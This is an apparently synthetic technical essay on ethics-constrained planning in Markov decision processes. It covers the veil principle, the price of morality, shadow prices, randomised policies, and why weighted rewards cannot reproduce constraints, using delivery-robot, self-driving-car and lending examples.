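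Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, proves the general result that every solution V that satisfies the constraints is at or above the optimal values V* in every state. TV denotes the values we get by taking the best action once and then receiving V. The constraints require V ≥ TV. Applying T to both sides preserves the inequality, so V ≥ TV ≥ T²V and so on. This sequence approaches V*, so V ≥ V*.

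A policy that gives up some reward for ethical reasons has values below V* in at least one state. The programme's constraints already exclude those values, and adding further bounds cannot make them feasible. The veil principle adds an upper bound of V_i(s_i) + τ and a lower bound of V_i(s_i) − τ on V_s. If the upper bound is below V*, the programme has no solution. If the lower bound is above V*, it raises V_s to a value that no policy can achieve. Otherwise, neither bound changes the solution.

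For example, suppose an older delivery robot is too wide for the shortcuts, so its value is −11.4 on block 1 and −6 on block 2. We veil the type of robot and set a tolerance of 5. By the principle's definition, the newer robot can comply by detouring on block 1 and taking the shortcut on block 2, because its values are then −6.9 and −1, which differ from the older robot's by 4.5 and 5. But the programme requires a value of at least −2.9 on block 1, and under the veil it can be at most −6.4, so the solver finds no solution. It finds none until the tolerance reaches 8.5, when the robot can take both shortcuts, so it never returns the moral policies in between.

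The lower bound can cause the opposite error. Suppose the robot is compared with a drone whose value is −0.5 everywhere except the goal, and the tolerance is 1. No policy meets the constraint, because the robot can't do better than −2.9 on block 1. But the solver can set V to −1.5 there and report success.

Inflated values can also mislead the robot. The paper obtains the policy by choosing the action that looks best according to V. Suppose block 1 also has a path into a park, with a reward of −1 for entering and −10 for leaving. The true value of being in the park is −10, but the veil raises it to −1.5. The park route then appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −2.35, which is higher than the shortcut's −2.9, so the robot enters the park and earns −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. It loses reward by accident, and nobody benefits. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) proves that such a loss is at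 most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the values, or 18 times with the robot's discount factor of 0.9.

Inflation cannot occur in the lane-merging example as the paper sets it up, because every vehicle has the same model and the same amoral value function V*. Let D be the largest difference in V* between two states that differ only in veiled factors. If τ is at least D, V* itself satisfies all the bounds, and the car always carries on. If τ is below D, the value of the better of those two states exceeds the other's by more than τ, which breaks its upper bound, so there is no solution. The threshold of 1.69 is therefore the largest advantage, in discounted time steps, that a selfish driver gets from being in one lane rather than the other. The other thresholds fit this explanation, since veiling both lane and movement allows every comparison that veiling either one allows, and its threshold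 of 1.78 is higher than those for lane (1.69) and movement (1.50).

The paper notes that one could still generate random policies from the veil solutions. But when the solution is V*, a policy that achieves those values can randomize only among actions that are equally good for the task, so the car still would not sacrifice any time.

As implemented, then, the veil principle can measure how unequal a situation is, but it can't make a car behave more fairly. To do that, a developer would have to limit the values of actual policies. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* (2026) put the limits of a constrained MDP in the occupancy programme, and one limit on value is easy to add there. The robot's value averaged over its starting points is a weighted sum of occupancies, so a developer could require that average to stay within 5 of the older robot's. The full principle limits the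 value from *every* state, which takes a separate set of occupancies for each starting state. The same policy must produce all of these sets, and that requirement isn't linear.

### The cost of modelling everyone

Counting people's welfare takes far more computation than comparing values behind a veil of ignorance. With two actions, 100 states for the agent, and four people with 100 states each, the paper's upper bounds are about 2.4 billion computations for the Golden Rule and 4.8 billion for act utilitarianism, but at most 120,000 for the veil if it covers one factor. In practice, Nashed and colleagues generated policies for problems of about this size in under a second, because most transitions are impossible and the software can skip them. Their largest timing test had 14 cars with over 1,700 states each.

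These bounds grow only in proportion to the number of people, because the software models each person separately. Planning for all 14 cars jointly could involve more than 10⁴⁵ combinations of states. Separate models need less computation, but they leave out how people affect one another. If Noah wakes up and shouts at the robot, he may wake Mia, and separate impact functions would have to include that indirect effect in advance.

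In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) found that most problems in consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are intractable, especially if an agent has to satisfy the ideal perfectly. He compares the difficulty to choosing from a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately, such as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes, may be horrible together, so finding the best salad from 30 ingredients can mean considering over a billion combinations. The ECAS principles avoid much of this difficulty by judging one action at a time and taking everyone's value function as given. But someone still has to work out those value functions, and a person's future welfare may depend on what the robot does next.

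The agent's own model can also become too large. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes a power company that sometimes has to cut off neighbourhoods when demand is too high. If its model groups several neighbourhoods together, some people lose power unnecessarily. Dividing them more finely prevents this but multiplies the number of states, just as recording the traffic on every road would for the self-driving car. Adding a factor for backup generators, which make an outage less harmful, would multiply the number of states again.

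### Who gets left out

The 2021 paper argues that developers are less likely to forget people if they have to list them. For example, a duty to tell the truth limits the moral community to those who can communicate, and a duty to stay in lane may protect other motorists while neglecting cyclists and construction workers. But the list can still be too short. The lane-merging experiment includes only motorists, although the paper says that a reasonable community would also contain cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency vehicles. A developer who defines the community as "motorists" and models all of them has an inclusive ECAS by definition, so the label doesn't show that anyone checked for missing groups.

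*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' welfare to the reward instead of imposing a constraint, and a "caring coefficient" sets how much each agent counts. A small experiment in the paper shows how leaving out an agent's welfare can make that agent worse off. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 in reward whenever someone walks through it. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, agent 1 walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 in reward to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer route.

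In an ECAS, the effect of leaving someone out depends on the principle. The Golden Rule principle checks each person separately, so an omission can only make it too lenient, and a developer can add people later without changing the judgements about everyone else. The utilitarian principle adds everyone's welfare together, so an omission can also make it forbid the right action. If the robot's model leaves out the neighbour who is waiting for her medicine, ringing the bell appears only to lower Noah's welfare by 3. With a tolerance of 1.9, the principle then forbids ringing the bell, which it would require if the model included the neighbour.

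Including someone also means deciding how to measure their welfare. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which is an old problem in philosophy. In the 2021 paper, Nashed and colleagues suggest putting everyone's values on a common scale and using a tolerance between 0 and 1. That makes the numbers comparable, but it can give too much weight to people with little at stake. If the worst the robot can do to Noah is annoy him and the worst it can do to Mia is injure her, rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 counts his annoyance as much as her injury.

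Even an accurate model can lead to unfair decisions. In the power company's case, one neighbourhood may be more likely to have shortages only because the city has neglected the infrastructure there, and that neglect may follow racial lines. A planner that relies on the correct probability could keep cutting off the same people. Nashed and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey that models for sequential decisions usually don't record race or gender, so a developer can't simply add a constraint that requires equal treatment of groups. They also knew of no general method for predicting how changing the states or rewards would affect the people involved, and no rigorous empirical study of whom deployed systems of this kind had harmed.

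## The price of morality: definition, calculation and measurements

Counting the welfare of others, like obeying any other moral principle, can make an agent worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues proposed a measure of this loss, the price of morality, in their 2020 paper, and both of the 2021 papers use the same definition:

$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty = \max_{s} \left| V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|.$$

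Here π* is the optimal amoral policy and π*_ρ is the optimal moral policy. The price of morality is the most value the agent loses in any state by following the moral policy instead of the amoral one. With a tolerance of 1.9, for example, the delivery robot's moral policy has a value of −4.9 on block 1, and its amoral policy has a value of −2.9. The two policies have equal values on block 2 and at the goal, so the price is 2.

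Nashed and colleagues mention the mean, median and sum of the losses as alternatives to the maximum, which they prefer because it is conservative and because an average can hide a large loss in a few states. The robot's losses in its three states are 2, 0 and 0. The median is 0, even though the limit causes a loss in one state, and the mean is 0.67. The mean also depends on how the developer divides the states. In the five-state version of the model, the mean falls to 0.4 and the maximum stays at 2, although the robot behaves as before.

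### Losses in states the agent never reaches

The maximum covers every state, including those the agent never visits, where the occupancy programme does not determine the policy's actions. Suppose every delivery begins on block 2. The shortcut there has a penalty of 1, which is within the tolerance of 1.9, so the robot always takes it and loses no value to the moral constraint. The software must still assign an action to block 1, although the choice affects no delivery. The price is 0 if it assigns the shortcut, but 4 if it assigns the detour, which lowers the value on block 1 from −2.9 to −6.9.

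The error can be much larger than this. The self-driving car described earlier can stay where it is, which takes 120 seconds each time. If the software filled in "stay" for a place the car never passes through, the car would wait there forever, and its value there would be −1,200 with a discount factor of 0.9. The prices in the driving experiments look too small for this to have happened, so the software presumably handled such places sensibly, but the definition doesn't require it to.

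The amoral policy has the same problem if the developer finds it with the occupancy programme. Solving Bellman's equation instead avoids the problem, because it gives the best action in every state. For the moral policy, the developer can restrict the maximum to states that the policy has some chance of reaching.

Another solution is to measure the loss from the start:

$$\sum_s d(s)\left[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)\right],$$

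where d is the start distribution. This number is always well defined, because value from the start is exactly what the programme maximises, so all of its optimal solutions agree on it.

When every run begins on block 1 and the tolerance is 1.9, both measures give 2. They differ when the loss comes late in a run. Suppose the robot travels for ten steps before it reaches block 1, and a rule forbids the shortcut there. The loss on block 1 is 4, but the loss from the start is 0.9¹⁰ × 4, or about 1.39. The measures also differ when runs begin in different places. If half the runs begin on each block, the robot takes the first shortcut with probability 0.95, so it loses 0.2 on block 1 and nothing on block 2. The maximum is 0.2 and the loss from the start is 0.1. A company that pays for all the deliveries should care about the loss from the start, while a customer whose parcels always begin on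 block 1 should care about the maximum.

### The robot's price at every tolerance

The rest of the robot's calculation uses the loss from the start, which is block 1 in every run. The amoral policy has a value of −2.9. With a tolerance of 0, the robot has to detour twice, which lowers the value to −11.4, so the price of morality is 8.5.

As explained earlier, the robot uses its tolerance first on block 2, where each unit gains 5 in value, and then on block 1, where each unit gains 2. The price therefore falls to 4 at a tolerance of 0.9 and to 0 at 2.9. In symbols, the price at tolerance t is

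$$\text{price}(t) = \begin{cases} 8.5 - 5t & \text{if } 0 \le t \le 0.9, \\ 5.8 - 2t & \text{if } 0.9 \le t \le 2.9, \\ 0 & \text{if } t \ge 2.9. \end{cases}$$

The price never rises as the tolerance increases, because any policy that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one. The curve is also convex, so it flattens as the tolerance increases. Intuitively, the robot uses its first bit of tolerance where it saves the most time.

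Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. If we average the occupancies of the best policies for two different limits, the averages still satisfy the flow equations, so some policy has these occupancies. Its value and expected penalty are weighted sums of occupancies, so they are the averages of the two original policies' values and penalties. The new policy therefore meets the average of the two limits. The best policy for that average limit is at least as good, so its price is at most the average of the two prices. The proof also covers problems with several limits and with continuous states, such as a robot's exact position.

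### Shadow prices

The slopes 5 and 2 are examples of *shadow prices*. In economics, a shadow price is the most a firm would pay for one more unit of a scarce resource, which equals the extra profit it could make from that unit. Here the scarce resource is the tolerance, which limits how much the robot may disturb people. With a tolerance of 1.9, the robot would gain 2 in value from one more unit of tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, it would gain 5 in value per unit of added tolerance until the tolerance reached 0.9.

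Software for linear programmes usually reports shadow prices with the solution, as dual values or Lagrange multipliers. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that these give a one-sided guarantee. A large multiplier means that tightening the limit will certainly make the optimal value much worse, while a small one means that loosening the limit can't improve it much. For the robot with a tolerance of 1.9, the shadow price of 2 predicts that tightening the limit to 0.5 will raise the price of morality from 2 to 4.8, but the actual price is 6. It also predicts that loosening the limit to 3.5 will lower the price to −1.2, but the price stops at 0. The shadow price can therefore underestimate how much a stricter limit raises the price of morality and overestimate how much a looser one lowers it, but never the reverse.

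The curve has a corner at a tolerance of exactly 0.9. Tightening the limit there lowers the achievable reward by 5 per unit, while loosening it raises the reward by only 2 per unit, so any number from 2 to 5 is a valid multiplier and the solver may report any of them. At tolerances of 2.9 and above, the limit no longer affects what the robot does, and the shadow price is 0.

By the same reasoning, a policy that breaks its limit can outperform the optimal moral policy by at most the size of the violation times the multiplier. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) uses this bound in a proof. If the robot's tolerance is 1.9 and rounding errors let it reach an expected penalty of 1.91, it gains at most 0.02.

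Shadow prices can also give a company a reason to move disturbance from one place to another. Suppose one robot has a tolerance of 0.5 and an identical robot in another district has a tolerance of 1.9. Moving 0.1 of tolerance from the second robot to the first gains the company 0.5 and loses it 0.2, a net gain of 0.3, with no change in total disturbance. But people in the first district now put up with disturbance that people in the second used to bear. The calculation assumes that a unit of disturbance counts the same wherever it falls, which the residents may dispute.

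### What it costs to ban randomness

The smooth price curve depends on policies that randomise. At a tolerance of 1.9, the robot's best policy is an equal mixture of taking only the second shortcut (price 4) and taking both (price 0), so its price is 2. If the developer bans randomised policies, the robot has to take only the second shortcut, and the price doubles to 4.

| Tolerance | Price with random policies | Price with fixed policies only |
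|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.45 | 6.25 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 0 |

The residents benefit from the extra 2 because the robot no longer disturbs anyone on block 1, which lowers its expected penalty from 1.9 to 0.9. Banning randomness has in effect tightened the limit to 0.9, and the company loses the usual shadow price of 2 for the unit it gives up.

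With fixed policies only, the price falls in steps as the tolerance rises, so it is not convex and shadow prices are of little use. Raising the tolerance from 1.9 to 2.4 does not change the price, and a developer who tried it might conclude that the limit wasn't constraining the robot. Raising it to 2.9 would lower the price by 4.

### When the maximum hides an improvement

Nashed and colleagues found in their lane-merging experiment that raising the tolerance doesn't always lower the price of morality, even when it changes the policy. Under the act-utilitarian principle, a higher tolerance sometimes improved the car's performance without lowering the price, because the improvement came in states other than the one with the largest loss.

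We can reproduce this with the delivery robot. Suppose some runs begin on a block 3, which leads straight to the goal. The shortcut there has a reward of −1 and a penalty of 1.5, and the detour has a reward of −3. As under the Golden Rule principle, the limit applies to each action separately. With a tolerance of 1.2, the robot can't take the shortcuts on blocks 1 and 3, so it loses 4 units of reward on block 1 and 2 units on block 3. Raising the tolerance to 1.6 permits the shortcut on block 3 and removes the loss there, but the maximum loss is still 4 because nothing has changed on block 1. If half of the runs begin on each block, the expected loss from the start falls from 3 to 2.

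The maximum keeps attention on the worst-affected state, as intended, but it is a poor guide for choosing a tolerance because it can miss every improvement outside that state. Principles with equal prices can also produce different behaviour. In the lane-merging experiment, the same costly action set the price under both the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism, although the two principles mostly produced different policies.

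Nashed and colleagues also warn that act utilitarianism has an "unbounded" price. It always has a solution, so the software returns a policy however much value the agent loses. In any particular discounted problem, the loss is bounded. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a car that loses 1 per time step can't lose more than 10 in total. But a car that let everyone else go first could lose nearly that much. It would never merge, and people wouldn't want to ride in it.

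### Measurements in a library and a city

The first published measurement is for the library robot that Svegliato and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. The robot's quieter but longer path has a price of morality of 12.7, or 15.2% of the amoral policy's value, which implies that this value is about 84 in magnitude.

In 2021, Svegliato and colleagues reported the price of morality for three trips with their self-driving car, as a percentage of the amoral policy's value. The standard car, which follows no ethical framework, has a price of 0 by definition.

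| Framework and setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states: hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states: hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars: cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

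The prices in the first row are roughly what we would expect from the speed limits. A car that has to avoid hazardous states drives at the limit instead of 10 miles per hour above it, which makes a mile take 40% longer on a city street, 22% longer on a county road and 13% longer on a highway. The price therefore depends at least as much on the map as on the ethics, and a price of about 15% suggests a trip mostly on highways.

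Which framework has the lower price of morality also depends on the trip. A tolerance of 6 for neglected duties has a lower price than forbidding hazardous states on the first two trips, but a higher price on the third.

The duty rows fit the convex shape of the robot's curve. A tolerance of 0 has the same effect as forbidding both hazardous and inconsiderate states, so the price on the first trip would be 21.13%. Raising the tolerance in steps of 3 lowers the price by 5.06, 4.11 and 4.05 percentage points. The reductions are 5.83, 4.72 and 4.65 on the second trip, and 3.62, 2.93 and 2.50 on the third. Each step lowers the price by less than the one before, as expected if the car uses its tolerance first where it saves the most time.

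The last row contradicts the paper's own formula. Its prices should be no higher than those in the row above, but the price nearly doubles on the first trip and more than quadruples on the second. The software probably required the car to be cautious and proactive at once. If so, the error may come from the notation, because the paper writes both combinations as unions of two sets. A union of forbidden states makes the rule stricter, but a union of exemplary trajectories makes it looser. A developer who wants the stricter car can apply the virtue principle separately to each set of trajectories and require a policy to satisfy both.

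Svegliato and colleagues conclude from the table that the price is appropriate for each framework, because it rises with more forbidden states, falls with more tolerance and rises with more exemplary trajectories. For the first two frameworks, this is a useful check on the software, but any correct program would pass it, since a stricter constraint can't lower the price. For virtue ethics, the rising price should have led them to question the result.

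### When avoiding hazards helped the task

The price of morality can't be negative if the amoral policy is the best for the task. The rescue vehicles of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues seem to be a counterexample. Each of their five agents ran on the same 1,000 random maps, which were 20-by-20 grids with five victims and five 4-by-4 hazard zones. The user assigned one victim to the agent, which had to reach that victim within 45 time units and later deliver them to a safe haven. Entering a hazardous cell broke a norm and took six time units instead of one.

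The amoral agent, which ignores hazards, completed its assigned rescue in 72.6% of runs, while the "deontic" agent, which avoids hazards, did so in 81.3%. Avoiding hazards helped because a longer route around them was often quicker than a short one through them.

The amoral agent wasn't optimal for its task, so this doesn't show that morality has a negative price. The agent took the direct route without accounting for the delay hazards would cause. An amoral planner that included this delay in its rewards would have gone around the hazards whenever that was quicker, even without a norm. In an ECAS, the amoral policy already includes such gains.

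The researchers then removed the delay, so that hazards broke a norm but took no extra time. The amoral agent now completed every assigned rescue, and could hardly have failed, because no two cells on the grid are more than 38 moves apart. The deontic agent completed 81.1%, so avoiding hazards lowered its completion rate by 18.9 percentage points. This is close to the share of the map covered by hazards, which is at most 80 of the 400 cells. Most of the failures therefore probably involved victims inside hazard zones, which the agent wouldn't enter. If so, the price of morality in this case consists largely of people left to die, and it is debatable whether the norm should be called moral.

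The result also depends on which rescues are counted. The "dutiful" agent avoids hazards but may pick up another victim if it can still reach the assigned one. Without the delay, it also completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues, a much lower share than the amoral agent. But it saved 1.54 people per run on average, while the amoral agent can save at most one, because it ignores everyone except the assigned victim.

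### The price of fairness

In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced a similar measure, the price of fairness, for a planner who divides resources among several people. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), which improves on their results, defines it as the relative loss in total utility from choosing a fair division instead of the one with the highest total. Because the total includes everyone's utility, a gain to one person offsets a loss to another. The price of morality measures only the loss in task performance, so gains to other people don't reduce it.

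Some authors take the worst case over all possible problems instead of over the states of one problem. *Proportional Fairness in Obnoxious Facility Location* (2023) considers where to put a facility that nobody wants nearby, such as a rubbish dump. It defines the price of fairness as the largest possible ratio, over all arrangements of people's homes, of the best welfare at any site to the best welfare at a fair site. A city can use this ratio to anticipate how much welfare fairness might sacrifice before it chooses a site or maps people's homes. For an ECAS without further restrictions, the worst case isn't informative, because one can always construct a problem in which acting ethically requires a longer detour.

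*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies how this price changes over time. A lender chooses borrowers from two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. A borrower who repays earns the lender a profit and gets a higher score, while one who defaults causes a loss and gets a lower score. Fairness requires the gap between the groups' average scores after lending to be at most α. The price is the worst-case share of profit that the lender gives up to meet this requirement.

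If the lender makes only one round of loans, this share approaches 100% as α approaches 0. This can happen even when the two groups' scores are almost identically distributed, at least if the lender avoids people who are likely to lose it money and damage their own scores. Over many rounds, the price can fall to zero. The lender accepts some borrowers who are unprofitable now but whose scores are likely to rise, and they become as profitable as anyone else once they reach the top of the scale. Jabbari and Wang describe the early loss as a down payment.

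The long-run result depends on generous assumptions. In one version, a borrower's score changes only after several loans, so that luck averages out. In both versions, α has to be large enough to allow for the people who never get a loan. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the lender that invested in borrowers earned more than one that maximised its immediate profit. As with the rescue vehicles, this baseline wasn't the best policy for the task. A selfish lender that planned 100 rounds ahead would make many of the same investments.

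An ECAS plans ahead by design, so its price of morality is less likely to be a short-term loss that disappears over time. The price can still look high if the task model leaves out later consequences. For example, residents tired of being disturbed may eventually persuade the city to ban delivery robots, so some detours are in the company's own interest. A model that included the ban would have a lower price of morality, even with the same tolerance.

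### What the price leaves out

The price is measured in the task's reward units. If we multiply all the robot's rewards by 10, the price at a tolerance of 1.9 rises from 2 to 20, although the robot behaves the same way. A percentage avoids this problem, but it changes when we add a constant to every reward. The loss of 2 is 69% of the amoral policy's value of −2.9. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, including the steps spent waiting at the goal, every policy's value rises by 10 and their ranking stays the same, but the loss is now 2 out of 7.1, or 28%. If we add 0.29 instead, the amoral value becomes 0 and the percentage is undefined. The similarity between the library robot's 15.2% and the car's 14.55% therefore means little.

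The price also depends on what the developer counts as part of the task. The standard car in the driving experiments always drives 10 miles per hour over the limit, so the 14.55% for avoiding hazardous states is the price of not speeding. If the developer had put the speed limit into the task model as a legal requirement, the price would be 0.

The price of morality doesn't measure how much a rule benefits other people. The price of forbidding the robot's shortcut on block 1 is 4, whether the rule is meant to protect sleeping patients or to avoid a street with an unlucky number. To compare the two rules, we need to know how much disturbance each prevents and how much that matters, and the formula includes neither. The penalties provide part of this information. With a tolerance of 1.9, the robot gives up 2 in value and reduces the expected penalty from 2.9 to 1.9. Whether this is a good exchange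 depends on how much a unit of penalty matters compared with a unit of reward, and separating the task from the ethics was meant to avoid that comparison.

A high price of morality is not by itself a reason to relax a constraint. An agent often does well without ethics because it harms others, and in those cases the price is highest where the constraint matters most. For example, the price of honesty would be very high for a robot that made money by stealing parcels.

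The price is more useful for deciding where to look for better options. The robot's loss at a tolerance of 1.9 comes entirely from block 1, where the detour's reward is 4 lower than the shortcut's. If the company found a detour there with a reward of −3 instead of −6, the robot could avoid disturbing anyone on block 1 at a price of 1. With the tolerance unchanged, it would still take the shortcut half the time, and the price would fall from 2 to 0.5.

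## Ethics as a constraint or as part of the reward

The developer of an ECAS never has to decide how much reward a unit of penalty is worth. In the main alternative approach, the developer makes that decision at the start by choosing a weight w. The developer then subtracts w times the penalty from the reward at every step, and the agent maximises the result as in any other MDP. This is a form of scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one reward by weighting and adding them.

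The delivery robot then earns −2 − 2w for taking the shortcut on block 1 and still earns −6 for the detour, so the shortcut is better if w is below 2. On block 2, it earns −1 − w for the shortcut, which is better than the detour's −6 if w is below 5.

| Weight | Robot's policy | Value for the task | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | both shortcuts | −2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 to 5 | second shortcut only | −6.9 | 0.9 |
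| above 5 | both detours | −11.4 | 0 |

The thresholds 2 and 5 are the shadow prices that the calculation produced in the previous section. Here the developer instead sets in advance a penalty for disturbing people, and the robot disturbs them wherever doing so saves enough time to make up for the penalty.

Ethics is easier to handle as a weighted term in the reward than as a constraint, because the result is an ordinary MDP. Dynamic programming then applies, and the best policy need not be random or depend on the starting state.

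### Why no weight reproduces a limit

With a tolerance of 1.9, the optimal moral policy always takes the second shortcut and takes the first one half the time. No weight makes this policy the only optimal one. With a weight of 1.99, the robot takes both shortcuts, for a penalty of 2.9, and with a weight of 2.01 it takes only the second, for a penalty of 0.9. With a weight of 2, the shortcut and the detour on block 1 are equally good, so the weighted score is −8.7 however often the robot takes the first shortcut. The optimal moral policy therefore ties with others, including taking both shortcuts every time, which exceeds the tolerance.

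Svegliato and colleagues object that adjusting the rewards makes an agent's behaviour hard to predict. Here, changing the weight by 0.02 changes the robot's value by 4, whereas raising the tolerance from 1.89 to 1.91 changes it by only 0.04. They also object that a single objective forces the developer to convert between things that have no common measure. That objection is weaker, because a limit also implies a rate of exchange, its shadow price, though the developer doesn't have to choose it.

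The general argument uses the Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi - \lambda\,(C^\pi - \tau), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

In the Lagrangian V − λ(C − τ), V is the policy's value, C its expected penalty, τ the tolerance and λ ≥ 0 the multiplier. Suppose one player picks the policy to maximize this expression, and a second player then picks λ to minimize it. If the expected penalty exceeds the tolerance, the second player can push the expression towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the penalty is within the tolerance, the second player can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the policy's value. The first player should therefore choose the optimal moral policy.

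For a fixed λ, the term λτ is a constant, so the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP whose reward is the task reward minus λ times the penalty. One approach is to find the right λ once and then solve that MDP. For the robot, the highest number the first player can reach is −2.9 − λ when λ is at most 2, and −6.9 + λ when λ is between 2 and 5. This number is lowest at λ = 2, where it equals −4.9. That is the value of the optimal moral policy, so the right multiplier exists and gives the right value.

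It still doesn't give the right policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that solving the weighted problem can always return a fixed policy, which is wrong if every fixed policy is suboptimal under the limit. The post calls this the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even with any strategy, including always playing rock. But only the even mixture is safe, because Bob could change his play to exploit any other. Similarly, taking both shortcuts is a best reply to λ = 2, but it does badly if λ can change.

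Even if a developer wants a fixed policy, there may be no weight that produces the best one. For the robot with a tolerance of 1.9, any weight between 2 and 5 produces the best fixed policy, which is to take only the second shortcut. But suppose the detour on block 1 has a reward of −8 instead of −6, and the tolerance is 2. The best fixed policy is now to take only the first shortcut, which has a value of −7.4, compared with −8.9 for taking only the second. No weight produces this policy, because the robot takes the first shortcut only if the weight is below 3 and avoids the second only if the weight is above 5.

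### What a single reward can express

A designer could also try a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the original two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which goals a reward can express when it depends only on the current state and action. If expressing a goal only means making the desired policy optimal, then a suitable reward exists for every fixed policy. For instance, the agent could earn 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. But the designer can write that reward only after finding the policy, which is what the reward was supposed to help with.

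Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies in the right order. In a complex environment a program rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They prove that if any single reward passes this test for a goal that combines several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards passes it too. No single reward passes the test for a goal with a limit, except in degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy meets.

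The robot example shows why. In their version of a constrained goal, policies over the limit rank by how close they come to meeting it, and policies within the limit rank by their value. With a tolerance of 1.9, taking only the second shortcut ranks above taking neither, so the second shortcut must raise the total reward. But taking only the first shortcut ranks above taking both, since its penalty of 2 is closer to the limit than 2.9, so the second shortcut must lower the total. No reward on block 2 can do both, because the state doesn't record what the robot did on block 1. The five-state model does record it, and a suitable reward there can rank these four policies correctly. The theorem implies that even in this model, no reward can rank all the random policies correctly.

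These results bear on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly what the hypothesis assumes, without confirming or refuting it. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and gambles on them, and proves that a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for rational choice under risk. The fifth requires that putting the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

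A limit on an average can break two of the classic axioms. The first is *independence*, which requires that if we prefer A to B, we also prefer a gamble between A and some C to the same gamble between B and C. Let A be taking only the second shortcut and B be taking both. With a tolerance of 1.9, A is preferable because B exceeds it. Now suppose a coin flip decides each run, and on heads the robot detours on both blocks. If tails means A, the expected penalty is 0.45 and the value is −9.15. If tails means B, the penalty is 1.45 and the value is −7.15. Both gambles are within the tolerance and the one with B has the higher value, so the preference reverses.

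The other axiom, *continuity*, requires a break-even point. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C should be exactly as good as B. Let A be the optimal moral policy, whose penalty is exactly 1.9, B taking only the second shortcut, and C taking both. Adding even a one-in-a-million chance of C to A breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than B. Without that chance, A is better than B, so there is no break-even point. (Bowling and colleagues make the same point with an abstract example, but the history they use as the forbidden option actually meets their limit. Another history from the same example would work.)

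Limits can be rational, even though it seems odd that a noisy run becomes acceptable because other runs are quiet. A limit often comes from outside the agent, as a law or an agreement with the residents. If a company wants to deliver parcels quickly and has promised to keep average disturbance below 1.9, its preferences about parcels are coherent, and the reversals come from the promise. If the company itself cared about disturbance, and cared about each unit equally, a weight would represent its preferences better than a limit.

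### When a large enough weight works

Scalarisation is easier to justify when the ethical requirement is full compliance. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an individual reward for its task and an ethical reward with two parts. One part punishes breaches of norms, and the other rewards praiseworthy acts that go beyond them. A policy is *ethical* if it does as well as possible on both parts, and *ethical-optimal* if it also earns the most individual reward of any ethical policy.

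They prove that if an ethical policy exists, then some weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. Each unethical fixed policy earns less ethical reward than an ethical one, so its total reward is lower once the weight is high enough. There are only finitely many fixed policies, so some weight is high enough for all of them. Above that weight, only ethical policies can be optimal, and the optimal ones are those with the highest individual reward.

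Their algorithm finds the smallest sufficient weight, to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible. It first computes the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight. It then takes the two policies on the hull with the most ethical reward and calculates the weight at which the first overtakes the second. It can ignore the other policies because the optimal policy moves along the hull in order of increasing ethical reward as the weight rises, so the second policy is the last to be overtaken.

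The "public civility game" illustrates this. An agent on its way to a destination finds garbage blocking its path, with another agent beside it. It can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a wastebasket, which takes longer. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other step. The ethical reward is −10 for hitting the other agent and 10 for using the wastebasket. Three policies are on the hull.

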